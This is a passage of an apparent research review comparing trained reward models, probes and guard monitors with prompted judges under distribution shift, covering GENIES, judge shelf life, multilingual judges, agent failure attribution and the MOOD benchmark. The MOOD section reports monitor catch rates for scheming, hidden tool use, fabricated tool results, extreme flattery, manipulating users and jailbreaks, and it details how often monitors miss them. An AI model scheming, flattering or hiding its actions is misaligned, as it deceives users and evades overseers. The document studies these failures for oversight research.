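| alpaca_low_quality → alpaca_high_quality | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| alpaca_short → alpaca_long | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The source alpaca_mmlu, which appears in eight rows, mixes general instructions with multiple-choice exam questions.

A positive number means that a method beat the likelihood baseline, though not necessarily that it beat a coin. Subtracting the Random column answers the second question, because the baseline cancels out:

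(S − Z)/T − (0.5 − Z)/T = (S − 0.5)/T

The result is approximate. The Random column seems to come from actual random guesses, since on wrong_arc the formula gives 0.33 where the table has 0.36. Differences of two or three hundredths therefore mean little. Averaging the columns also gives results about 1 to 4 points above the published averages, for example 8% for LoRA instead of 4%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is too small to change the reading of individual tasks.

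On ten of the 15 tasks, at least one method beats both the baseline and random guessing by 0.05 or more, but no method does so on the other five.

**Tasks on which the baseline was strong.** No method in the table beats the baseline on code_easy → code_hard or alpaca_mmlu → raven_matrices. These are the clearest examples of training that failed to help, because the baseline was well above chance on both. On the programming task, LoRA and Mass Mean Shift were also well above chance, so both carried something over from easy problems to hard ones, but it was less useful than asking which program was more predictable. CRA, the best of the five methods on this task, tied with the baseline, with a result that rounds to zero.

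Raven matrices are puzzles in which the solver must complete a pattern. No method ties the baseline on them, and CRA comes closest at −0.07. The source is a poor match for the puzzles, but training LoRA on easier puzzles of the same kind still left it roughly level with the baseline, or slightly behind it. Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B with LoRA on easy Raven matrices and tested it on these same harder ones. It reached 75% elicitation, meaning 75% of the target-trained ceiling, which they describe as moderate generalization from easy to hard. The Random column implies that the likelihood baseline reached at least about 78%, because T can't exceed 1 and Z/T is therefore at least 0.5 + 0.28.

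Training sometimes helped even when the baseline was strong. LoRA trained on history questions in a textbook setting scored 0.26 on history questions in a fictional setting. The baseline was already at 72% of the ceiling or better, so LoRA must have come close to it. CRA came almost as close to the ceiling on US history after training on Raven matrices, and all four methods that use source labels made solid gains on alpaca_hard. Gains on ranking_logic, which has puzzles about ordering objects, were at most 0.05.

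The task in **wrong_arc** is to choose the wrong answer to a science question. The likelihood baseline scored only 18.4%, and LoRA, Mass Mean Shift, LAT and CRA all scored lower. LoRA's −0.09 corresponds to about 10% accuracy, so it picks the factually correct answer about nine times in ten. These methods trained on exam questions where the correct choice is also the factually correct answer, so the labels did not distinguish the two.

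CCS scores 0.38, well above the other methods but close to the 0.36 for random guessing. It was right about 55% of the time, so it did better than the others mainly because it hadn't learned what they had learned. CCS is within 0.05 of Random on ten of the 15 tasks, so it looks better where the baseline is worse. It is also never below Random, which is a little surprising for a method that trains without labels, because nothing in its training determines which end of its direction means "true". The paper's description of CCS doesn't explain how the team decided which end to use.

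**reward_seeking.** Every method beats the zero-shot baseline by 1 to 3 points, but the baseline is right only 48.3% of the time, so random guessing beats it too. The methods' accuracies are between about 49% and 51%. The published accuracies for this target are consistent with a test set of 750 pairs, on which guessing would usually score within 3.6 points of 50%. No method learned anything useful for this task, even though training on the target itself raised accuracy to 91.9%. Counting the tasks on which each method beat zero-shot would still give all five methods a win here.

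**Tasks on which the baseline was far below chance.** In alpaca_low_quality → alpaca_high_quality, each source pair contrasts a poor response with a worse one, and both responses in each target pair are better than those. This is one of the closest analogies in GENIES to the overseer's problem, where people can rank weak research proposals but not strong ones. All five methods beat the baseline, some by a wide margin, but none is meaningfully better than guessing. Mass Mean Shift scores 0.16 below Random, even though its score of 0.22 looks respectable.

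The largest number in the table, 0.63 for Mass Mean Shift on alpaca_short → alpaca_long, is inflated for the same reason. In this shift, the better response changes from the shorter one to the longer one, and the likelihood baseline is wrong almost every time on the target. LoRA's score of 0.00 means it only matches that baseline, so it is also wrong almost every time. Mass Mean Shift avoids this error but beats chance by only about 0.11. On truthful_qa, LAT and CRA beat the baseline by 0.10 and 0.09 but are no better than chance, while LoRA and CCS do beat chance, with accuracies of about 64%.

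Clymer and colleagues report that Mass Mean Shift, their best method overall, was near or below chance on six of the 15 tasks. Going by the table, these are change_my_view, alpaca_high_quality, wrong_arc, truthful_qa, survival_influence and reward_seeking. The method beat the likelihood baseline on five of the six.

The methods differed widely on sycophancy_mimicry, which tests whether a reward model prefers responses that pander to the user. The baseline was close to chance, while LAT was right about 91% of the time, Mass Mean Shift 74%, LoRA 42% and CRA 29%. Someone who tested only LoRA or CRA would have concluded that training lowers accuracy. The training data mattered just as much as the method. When LoRA trained on Raven matrices instead of alpaca_mmlu, its accuracy on the same target was 94.4%.

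### Missing methods and further LoRA results

The per-task results leave out prompt-tuning, few-shot classification and LAT with its second prompt, so we can't conclude that no method in GENIES beat the baseline on hard programming problems or Raven matrices. Few-shot probably didn't beat it by much, since its accuracy stayed close to the baseline's across tasks. Prompt-tuning averaged −1%, but it could easily have beaten the baseline on either task. Clymer and colleagues released their datasets and code, so other researchers can recompute the missing figures.

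They also tested whether LoRA models trained on the sources of extreme shifts could handle the targets of probing shifts. LoRA lost to the likelihood baseline on five of these eight combinations, including the mathematics and personality_traits pairing:

| Source → target | LoRA | Likelihood baseline | Target-trained ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| raven_matrices → crt_1 | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| us_history → unhelpful_alpaca | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
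| us_history → punishment_avoidance | 52.5% | 53.2% | 99.6% |
| math → reward_seeking | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| code → wrong_arc | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |

The crt_1 dataset is based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. LoRA chose the intuitive answer far more often than the baseline did, so this is a real loss. The differences on the next three targets are small enough to be noise. On wrong_arc, LoRA trained on code scored 24 points above the baseline but still below 50%, which is worse than chance.

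For these losses, as for those in the main table, the ceiling was usually above 90%, so training on the target could produce an accurate reward model where training on the source did not. LoRA tended to make the same mistakes as the likelihood baseline, and on some shifts, including a few target examples in the training data changed the result completely. Neither observation alone shows why source training failed.

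### No rerun with a prompted judge

No published study appears to have rerun the GENIES shifts with an instruction-tuned model prompted as a judge. The closest reuse of the data is an unfinished software project, *Representation Preference Optimization* (2024), in which the developer wassname fine-tuned a model on unhelpful_alpaca and tested it on another GENIES dataset, illegal_dont_help. Direct preference optimization, the standard method in the comparison, trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It raised accuracy on new unhelpful_alpaca pairs from 6.4% to 90% but lowered accuracy on illegal_dont_help from 38.6% to 21.5%.

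Most of the project's alternative methods, which train the model's internal activations, scored between 73% and 89% on the second dataset, though one scored 15.7%. These are early results for one pair of datasets, and wassname still planned to average over five random seeds and tune each method's settings. The results fit the pattern in GENIES, where the choice of training method can determine whether a trained model beats a prompted judge, but they include no such judge for comparison.

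*IF-RewardBench* (2026) evaluates reward models alongside other judge models on instruction-following. Its instructions come from other collections, such as InfoBench and Multi-IF, and from real applications, so its results can't fill in the missing column for GENIES.

A rerun would take fairly little work, because each target needs only a judging prompt and a few hundred verdicts. It might change the results most on the tasks where the likelihood baseline did worst. A judge that is shown an instruction to give a wrong answer, and asked which response follows it, has a direct basis for rejecting the correct answer, which the likelihood baseline lacks. If the judge did well on wrong_arc and alpaca_long, many of the positive numbers in the table would turn negative. If it did worse than the baseline on hard programming problems, a trained model might beat the judge there after all.

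A zero-shot judge from the GPT family might share the biases that shaped the labels, because ChatGPT wrote much of the data and GPT-4 filtered it. The datasets have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. For a fair comparison, researchers would also have to rerun the trained methods on the newer model used as the judge.

GENIES gives only limited help in predicting what would happen with that newer model. Across all 69 shifts, LoRA's accuracy on LLaMA-30B correlated at 0.95 with its accuracy on LLaMA-13B and at 0.74 with its accuracy on OpenLLaMA-3B. On extreme shifts, trained accuracy rose faster with model size than the baseline did, which suggests that larger models might gain more from training. On probing shifts, trained accuracy did not improve with model size on average. Clymer and colleagues caution that their models are all within a factor of about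 ten in size, and that it is unclear how far these trends continue.

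## Checking the finding on newer judges, probes and monitors

GENIES does not include a comparison with a prompted, instruction-tuned model, but tests from 2025 and 2026 do. Prompting does clearly better in some of these comparisons, but training still helps in several others, including one in which the trained judge loses about a third of its accuracy after the shift.

Only one of the five studies below has a model choose the better of two responses. In the others, the model gives a score from 1 to 5, identifies the step at which an AI agent went wrong, or warns about a conversation. These four test the same idea on related tasks, so their results may not carry over fully to reward models.

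### Old judges and new responses

A judge trained this year will have to assess responses from models released next year. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* simulates this with Olympiad-style math problems. The source data contains responses from older models that solve 17% to 26% of the problems, and the target data contains responses from newer models that solve 42% to 50%. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so a judge can't pick the correct response by recognizing which model wrote it.

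The researchers trained three judges, each with a different method and about 70,000 examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations that reach the right verdict. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to prefer those explanations to ones that reach the wrong verdict. The third method combines the two. Each pair of responses is shown in both orders, and the judge must pick the correct response both times to score, so guessing independently each time would score 25% rather than 50%.

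The table shows accuracy (%) on newer models' responses to questions the judges had not trained on. The last column, the target-trained ceiling, gives the best result from any of the three methods after training on newer responses.

| Judge | Zero-shot | Supervised | DPO | Both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 41.9 | 33.9 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 41.9 | 54.9 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
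| Mistral-24B | 38.0 | 46.6 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Every trained judge beats its untrained version by 6 to 28 points. For Mistral-24B with DPO, differential elicitation is (65.36 − 38.03) / 71.14, or about 0.38. This judge reaches 92% of the ceiling without training on any responses from the newer models. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the two Mistral judges gained 6 to 18 points over their untrained versions after the same kind of shift.

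The study emphasizes how much accuracy the judges lost on newer models' responses, but most of that loss is weak evidence about the effect of training. All the judges were less accurate on newer models' responses than on older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points on the math problems. The untrained judges lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, probably because a stronger model's wrong answers are harder to spot. In four of the nine combinations of judge and method, the trained judge lost less than its untrained version.

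New questions are a better test of what a judge failed to learn in training. After DPO training on newer responses, Mistral-24B was right on 79.1% of pairs when the responses were new but the questions came from its training data, and on 69.7% when the questions were also unfamiliar. The untrained model scored about 38% on both sets, so the unfamiliar questions were not harder. The trained judge had evidently learned something about particular questions, perhaps their answers, that didn't help on others. It still beat the untrained model by 32 points on the unfamiliar questions.

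The zero-shot scores in this study are a weak baseline, however. A judge that chose at random but always kept its choice would score 50% under the both-orders rule, so the untrained judges must often have changed their verdicts when the order changed. Some of the gain from training may come from judges becoming more consistent rather than better at spotting errors. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders might have narrowed the gap.

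The study also doesn't compare the trained judges with a larger prompted judge. GPT-4o wrote the explanations used in training, so an overseer who could get those explanations could also have asked it for verdicts directly. Training improved these three models, but the study doesn't establish whether a trained 24-billion-parameter judge is better than a prompted frontier model.

### When the prompted model is much larger

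*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* includes larger models. Its judges read an instruction, a response and a scoring rubric, then score the response from 1 to 5. The source is a collection of 100,000 examples with machine-written feedback and scores, which the researchers translated from English into Spanish and Basque. The target is FLASK, 2,000 examples scored by people. For comparison, the researchers tested on RECON, whose 500 examples come from the same kind of process as the training data.

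The main comparison uses two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. The table gives the results on FLASK before and after full fine-tuning on all three languages. Higher correlation with human scores and lower mean squared error are better.

| Judge | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, fine-tuned | Error, zero-shot | Error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, English | 0.301 | 0.393 | 3.16 | 3.84 |
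| 8B, Spanish | 0.193 | 0.258 | 2.94 | 4.18 |
| 8B, Basque | 0.213 | 0.308 | 3.35 | 3.04 |
| 70B, English | 0.594 | 0.440 | 1.48 | 3.02 |
| 70B, Spanish | 0.476 | 0.350 | 1.66 | 2.68 |
| 70B, Basque | 0.424 | 0.336 | 2.50 | 2.08 |

In all three languages, fine-tuning lowered the 70B model's correlation and raised the 8B model's. An overseer who has the 70B model would do better to use it without fine-tuning. One who can run only the 8B model gains from fine-tuning, but the resulting correlation is still much lower than the prompted 70B model's in every language. Testing on familiar data would have favored fine-tuning the 70B model, because fine-tuning raised its correlation on the English part of RECON from 0.803 to 0.900.

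Correlation and mean squared error don't always improve together. In English, for example, the 8B model's ranking of responses improved while its scores moved further from the human ones. This is possible because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. A judge that adds one point to every correct score has a perfect correlation and a mean squared error of 1. Only the order matters when choosing between two responses, so correlation is the more relevant measure here. An overseer who accepts every response that scores at least 4 would also need the level to be accurate.

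After each pass through the training data, the 70B model gave more responses the maximum score of 5. The researchers suggest that the 8B model lacked the knowledge to judge well and benefited from the training, while the 70B model already judged well and mainly became overconfident. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

The 70B model's agreement with people rose slightly on conciseness, readability and insightfulness but fell on most other criteria, with notable drops in logical correctness and factuality. This pattern is worrying for an overseer judging research proposals, because a hidden mistake in a proposal matters more than readable prose.

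The size of the untrained 70B model's lead over its fine-tuned version is uncertain. A second set of results in the same paper gives the untrained model a correlation of 0.524 on English FLASK instead of 0.594, and its Spanish and Basque figures are lower too. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With the lower figures, the lead is 0.08 in English, 0.07 in Spanish and 0.04 in Basque. With 2,000 examples, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so the Basque lead could be noise. The untrained model is ahead in all three languages in both sets of results.

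Existing fine-tuned judges show a similar drop. Three versions of Prometheus, an open family of evaluation models from other researchers, reached correlations of about 0.83 on English RECON but only 0.28, 0.34 and 0.48 on English FLASK. An ordinary prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.53 on English FLASK, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.68.

But in the same study, trained judges beat zero-shot judges after a change of language. The researchers trained 8B judges only on English data and tested them on RECON in other languages. Averaged over three models, the trained judges' correlation was 0.66 in Spanish, against 0.47 for the zero-shot judges, and 0.64 against 0.57 in Basque. The training carried over better to new languages than from machine-written scores to human ones.

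### Removing a shortcut from the labels

Training can also go wrong when the source labels contain a shortcut. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an example in a benchmark for debugging AI agents. The benchmark's creators took logs of an agent called ALFAgent playing a text game and injected an error into one step of each. A judge reads the 30 steps of a log and names the faulty one. To do this properly, it has to compare steps and notice, for example, that the agent is about to put down a book it never found.

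Because of the injection method, the agent's written reasoning disappears from the log after the faulty step. Picking the last step that contains reasoning therefore identifies the faulty step in 310 of 311 logs, regardless of what the text says.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these logs with LoRA, using two random seeds for each, and tested them on tasks held out of training. They then removed the shortcut by having DeepSeek V4 Pro write plausible reasoning for every empty field after the error, leaving the error in place. The table shows how often each judge named the right step. Paired figures are for the two seeds.

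| Judge | Original logs (%) | Reasoning added after the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero-shot | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2 | 48.2 |

On the original logs, the fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. Adding the reasoning lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points, while it lowered GPT-4.1's by about 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by about 9. With it added, the 1.5-billion-parameter judges scored below their untrained version, which was close to guessing.

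A judge that loses more accuracy after the shift can still be the more accurate one, though. The fine-tuned 8B judges ended up 9 and 14 points more accurate than GPT-4.1, and about 17 and 22 points more accurate than the same model without training. For the altered logs, a fine-tuned 8B model was therefore a better choice than any zero-shot judge in the table. The evidence against training here is that accuracy on the original logs didn't show which judges would fail. All four training runs looked nearly perfect on those logs, but two were useless once the shortcut was gone.

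Two checks confirm that the judges relied on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields with one generic sentence, the fine-tuned judges lost between 1 and 59 points. When they added the same sentence to the steps before the error, which leaves the stopping point unchanged, accuracy stayed at 99.7% or higher for the two models they tested. The effect of the generic sentence depended heavily on the random seed, with one 1.5B judge scoring 70.4% and the other 40.5%.

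The added reasoning ended at step 30, but at most 8.4% of the judges' answers jumped there in any run, so the judges had not simply learned the rule about the last step with reasoning. Most wrong answers fell on other steps after the error, so a test that only looked for jumps to step 30 would have missed the problem.

A logistic regression was the most accurate method on the altered logs, ahead of the fine-tuned and prompted judges. Xu and Gao trained it on the frequencies of words and word pairs in each step's reasoning. It classifies each step separately, so it cannot use comparisons between steps or the point where the reasoning stops. It found the faulty step in every original log and in 91.0% of the altered ones. In a separate test, DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the reasoning at the faulty step. Without retraining, a version of the classifier that uses the whole step still found 95.8% of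 the errors, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4.1.

The trained classifier uses little compute and does clearly better under this shift, but it may be detecting how the errors got into the logs. Its strongest signals are common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Xu and Gao can't tell whether the reasoning at these steps states the mistake openly or carries traces of the injection. If it carries traces, the classifier's advantage should shrink on errors that agents make on their own.

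### Injected errors and natural ones

The test set of AFTraj, a second benchmark in the audit, has 108 injected errors and 55 natural failures. A monitor reads a log turn by turn and has to raise its first alarm for the turn where the failure happened. Xu and Gao trained a probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B, using logs from other tasks, and also prompted Qwen3-8B to do the job directly. Both methods therefore use the same model, although its extended reasoning mode was turned off.

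| Method | Injected (%) | Natural (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 38.0 | 58.2 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, zero-shot | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

Overall, the probe beats the prompted version of the same model by 17 points and has the highest score of any method tested, but on natural failures it trails by 27 points. The word-frequency classifier likewise beats GPT-4.1 on injected errors and trails it on natural ones. The two tie overall only because these differences happen to cancel out.

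The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of errors. The probe leads prompted Qwen3-8B by 39.8 points on injected errors and trails it by 27.3 on natural ones, so the two would tie if 27.3 / (39.8 + 27.3), or about 41%, of the errors were injected. In the test set, 66% are. The prompted model did better on natural errors, which are the kind an agent makes in ordinary use.

This conclusion needs some caution because the natural and injected failures also differ in task type. All the coding failures in the test set are injected, while most of the agentic failures are natural. When Xu and Gao looked only at the 68 agentic failures, the probe was 8.5 points more accurate on injected errors than on natural ones, and the confidence interval included zero. The gap in the full set was 46.9 points. The probe may therefore have struggled with agentic tasks rather than with natural failures in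 particular. It still scored only 39.7% on those 68 failures, compared with 52.9% for the prompted version of the same model.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

The AFTraj probe was trained on real logs of the same kind as the test logs. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, while the test data came from six other datasets, which include medical notes, conversations about mental health, attempts to provoke harmful replies, and exchanges in which a model uses software tools.

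The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80. The best designs combined information from every token rather than only the last one. McKenzie and colleagues compared these probes with prompted and fine-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families. To get a score from a prompted model, they wrote two continuations of the prompt, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and calculated the score from the model's probabilities for the two. They tried several prompts for each model.

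The probes transferred well, with about the same ranking accuracy as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They had a higher average AUROC than prompted Llama-3.1-8B and than Gemma-3-12B, whether prompted or fine-tuned. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probes, and prompted Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B scored highest. The probes read Llama-3.3-70B's activations, so prompting that model directly worked better than training a probe on them.

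AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be useful. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model baseline caught 55%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B had a lower AUROC than the probes but caught more high-stakes conversations at this false-alarm rate.

Suppose a monitor processes 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are high-stakes. The other 9,900 produce 99 false alarms at a 1% rate.

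| | Best probe | Best language-model baseline |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations caught | 43 | 55 |
| High-stakes conversations missed | 57 | 45 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Total flagged | 142 | 154 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 36% |

The better monitor catches 12 more of the 100 conversations with the same number of false alarms. But it still misses almost half of the 100, and nearly two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. Neither method could safely work alone. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about a millionth of the compute of the language-model monitors, which makes it attractive as a first filter before a more compute-intensive check.

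The test slightly favours the probe, because McKenzie and colleagues chose the probe's design using development data that came mostly from the same datasets as the test. The test is also easier for every method than real monitoring would be, because they discarded conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled both the source and the target data, so a method can score well by reproducing GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. The team checked samples by hand and reports that its own labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o's.

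Adding as few as 32 labelled target examples to the artificial training data improved the probes, and with more examples their average AUROC passed that of prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The activations therefore contained information that the probes had not learned to use from the source data alone. The artificial data still helped even when the team added 256 target examples.

### Failures left out of the training data

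Prompted models are difficult to test on harmful behaviour because commercial models have already had so much safety training that a failure new to the trained monitor may have been covered in the prompted one's training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling the training of both. (This is a different team from the Feng and colleagues who measured judges' consistency.) Its benchmark, MOOD, has a restricted training set and seven test sets with kinds of failure that are absent from the training set.

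The trained monitor, which the team calls a guard model, is a pretrained Gemma 2 9B model fine-tuned on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompted monitor starts from the same pretrained model, but the team trained it only to follow general instructions, with no specialized safety data. They then had it rate from 0 to 100 how well a conversation complied with a written set of principles. They set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations each monitor caught.

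| Kind of failure | Guard model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 50.1 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3 | 33.2 |
| Pretending that a software tool exists or worked | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Hiding the use of a software tool | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 10.7 |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9 | 20.2 |
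| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 13.8 |

Across the seven new kinds of failure, the guard model's catch rate averaged 31.3% and the prompted model's averaged 13.6%. Training helped on average, even though the guard model had lost about two-thirds of its original catch rate. The paper reports higher averages, 38.8% and 18.2%, but these match the table only if they include the familiar conversations in the first row.

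The guard model did best where the user's request was ordinary and only the reply was unusual, as in the last three rows. These conversations still resemble the training data in many ways. The prompted model did better on tool use and insecure code, where the requests looked unfamiliar, but mostly by tiny margins. Its only sizable lead was on hidden tool use, where it caught about 219 of 1,488 conversations and the guard model caught 42. Even there, it missed 85% of cases, which is too many for a useful monitor.

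Feng and colleagues say the prompted model did poorly partly because it occasionally gave a safe conversation a very low rating. The 1% threshold depends on only about 22 of the test set's 2,160 safe conversations, so a few bad ratings push it below the ratings of most unsafe conversations. A score based on the model's probabilities for two answers, like the one McKenzie and colleagues used, might have ranked the conversations more finely. Neither the rating method nor the small model shows prompting at its best.

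Feng and colleagues raised the guard model's results further by adding two detectors, trained without any examples of the new failures, that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data. One measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and the other measures how far the model's activations are from the usual ones. With both added, the average across the seven new kinds of failure rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. But the combined monitor also raised many false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. It flagged 97.8% of safe conversations that the team had translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none and the prompted model flagged 2.2%. With only the activation detector, adding 20 Swahili examples to its data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%.

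In MOOD, safety training beat prompting when the prompted model had no safety training. An overseer would normally prompt a model with extensive safety training, but the benchmark deliberately excludes such models, so it doesn't test the choice an overseer would face. The result is compatible with the idea that prompted judges win elsewhere because of earlier training, but confirming this would require a test that varies only that training.

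### Who won, and against which baseline

The table below lists the direct comparisons. "Same model" means the trained and prompted versions start from the same weights. The studies use different scales, so the sizes of the leads can't be compared across rows.

| Study | Target | Trained method | Prompted baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* | Newer models' answers to new math questions | Judges with 8B to 24B parameters | Same model | Trained, by 6 to 28 points |
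| *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* | Human scores, English | Latxa 70B | Same model | Prompted, correlation 0.59 to 0.44 |
| *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* | Human scores, English | Latxa 8B | Same model | Trained on correlation, 0.39 to 0.30; prompted on squared error |
| *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* | Human scores, English | Latxa 8B | Latxa 70B | Prompted, correlation 0.59 to 0.39 |
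| *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* | Spanish, after training on English | 8B judges | Same models | Trained, correlation 0.66 to 0.47 |
| Xu and Gao | ALFAgent logs without the shortcut | Qwen3-8B | Same model; GPT-4.1 | Trained, 64% to 69% against 47% and 55% |
| Xu and Gao | ALFAgent logs without the shortcut | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same model | Prompted, 6% to at most 2% |
| Xu and Gao | ALFAgent logs without the shortcut | Word-frequency classifier | GPT-4.1 | Trained, 91% to 55% |
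| Xu and Gao | AFTraj, injected errors | Probe on Qwen3-8B | Same model | Trained, 78% to 38% |
| Xu and Gao | AFTraj, natural failures | Probe on Qwen3-8B | Same model | Prompted, 58% to 31% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Six outside datasets, AUROC | Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | Same model | Prompted |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Six outside datasets, 1% false alarms | Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | Best language-model baseline | Baseline, 55% to 43% |
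| Feng and colleagues | Seven new kinds of failure, 1% false alarms | Gemma 2 9B guard model | Same pretrained model, trained to follow instructions | Trained, 31% to 14% |

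## Testing whether the judge's earlier training explains its lead

An overseer's 650 labelled grocery lists are a small, narrow set compared with the instructions and preferences that an instruction-tuned model has already trained on. The first explanation for the judge's lead is that training on these lists teaches the model little new about judging and may damage what it already knew. The zero-shot judge would then win because it is the same model without that damage.

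This explanation predicts that the judge's lead will be smaller for a base model, which has had no such training, and larger for models with broader post-training (everything a developer does after text prediction). It also predicts that training will preserve the judge's accuracy on the target if it keeps the weights close to their original values, so a lightly trained model should at least match the judge. That result would not by itself show that instruction tuning is responsible, because text prediction alone could have given the model the ability that narrow training damages.

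### The mistakes that GENIES reward models share with the likelihood baseline

Because GENIES used base models, it shows what happens when text prediction is the only earlier training. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of LLaMA-30B trained with LoRA correlated at 0.7 with the accuracy of the likelihood baseline. Clymer and colleagues checked whether this was because the model is more capable on some targets than on others, but the correlation with the target-trained ceiling was below 0.07. The ceiling was close to 100% on most targets, so it can't explain why accuracy after source training varied so much.

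The reward model and the baseline also made many of the same mistakes. They agreed on 70% of target examples, while the reward model was right on only 66%. The reward model therefore predicted the baseline's choices better than it picked the response that follows the instruction, even though its labels favored that response. The 70% is not conclusive, because two methods that succeed and fail on the same tasks will often agree even if their errors within each task are unrelated. Comparing examples within each task gives stronger evidence. On most shifts, the reward model did worse on the examples the baseline got wrong than on those the baseline got right.

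This overlap is surprising because a reward model has no built-in tendency to score likely text higher. Its final layer starts out random, and swapping the "good" and "bad" labels in training would have reversed its rankings.

The reward model might have learned predictability as a shortcut. A baseline that always picks the more predictable response was right on 78% of source examples for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing shifts. If reward models had learned this shortcut, those trained on sources where the baseline was more accurate should have shared more of its mistakes. Clymer and colleagues took the target examples that the reward model, the baseline or both got wrong, and calculated the proportion that both got wrong. The correlation between this proportion and the baseline's source accuracy was only 0.2, which is weak support for the shortcut explanation and, with 69 shifts,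 hard to distinguish from no relationship.

They also trained on sources where the baseline was wrong more often than right. A model that learned from these sources to prefer unpredictable responses should have done worst where the baseline did best, but the trained models' accuracy showed no visible correlation with the baseline's. However, these sources were narrow. For example, the preferred responses in the sycophancy data often contain the same words, so a model could learn those words and ignore predictability. The result also suggests that labels can remove a model's preference for likely text when they contradict it.

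Larger models' mistakes overlapped more with the baseline's, although larger models might have been expected to rely less on predictability. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, are more salient to the model, so training picks them up first when the labels fit several features equally well. They consider their evidence for this weak. They also found that differential elicitation correlated strongly across training methods, and took this as a sign that the methods use similar features. Part of that correlation is automatic, because every method's score subtracts the same baseline accuracy.

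Whichever account is right, the tendency to resemble the baseline in these results comes from pretraining. No one had trained LLaMA to follow instructions or match preferences, and the baseline it resembled was its own text prediction. The finding therefore helps explain why trained reward models fail, but not why a prompted judge would succeed. An instruction-tuned judge was also pretrained, so for it to succeed, its later training would have to have changed how it uses the same features.

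### Preferences that outlast the labels

A similar pull appears in reward models that developers use. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The team found the same split in the probabilities that both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma assign to these words, so it predates instruction tuning.

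Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs in their experiments, about 150 times the size of a GENIES source set.

One-word answers about values don't measure accuracy on a target task, since a reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" has not made an error. In GENIES, 650 labels were enough for LoRA to reach 94% accuracy when there was no shift. Together, the two studies suggest that a few hundred labels can change a model's judgments on similar examples while many of its earlier leanings remain on other examples.

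### Base models and broader post-training

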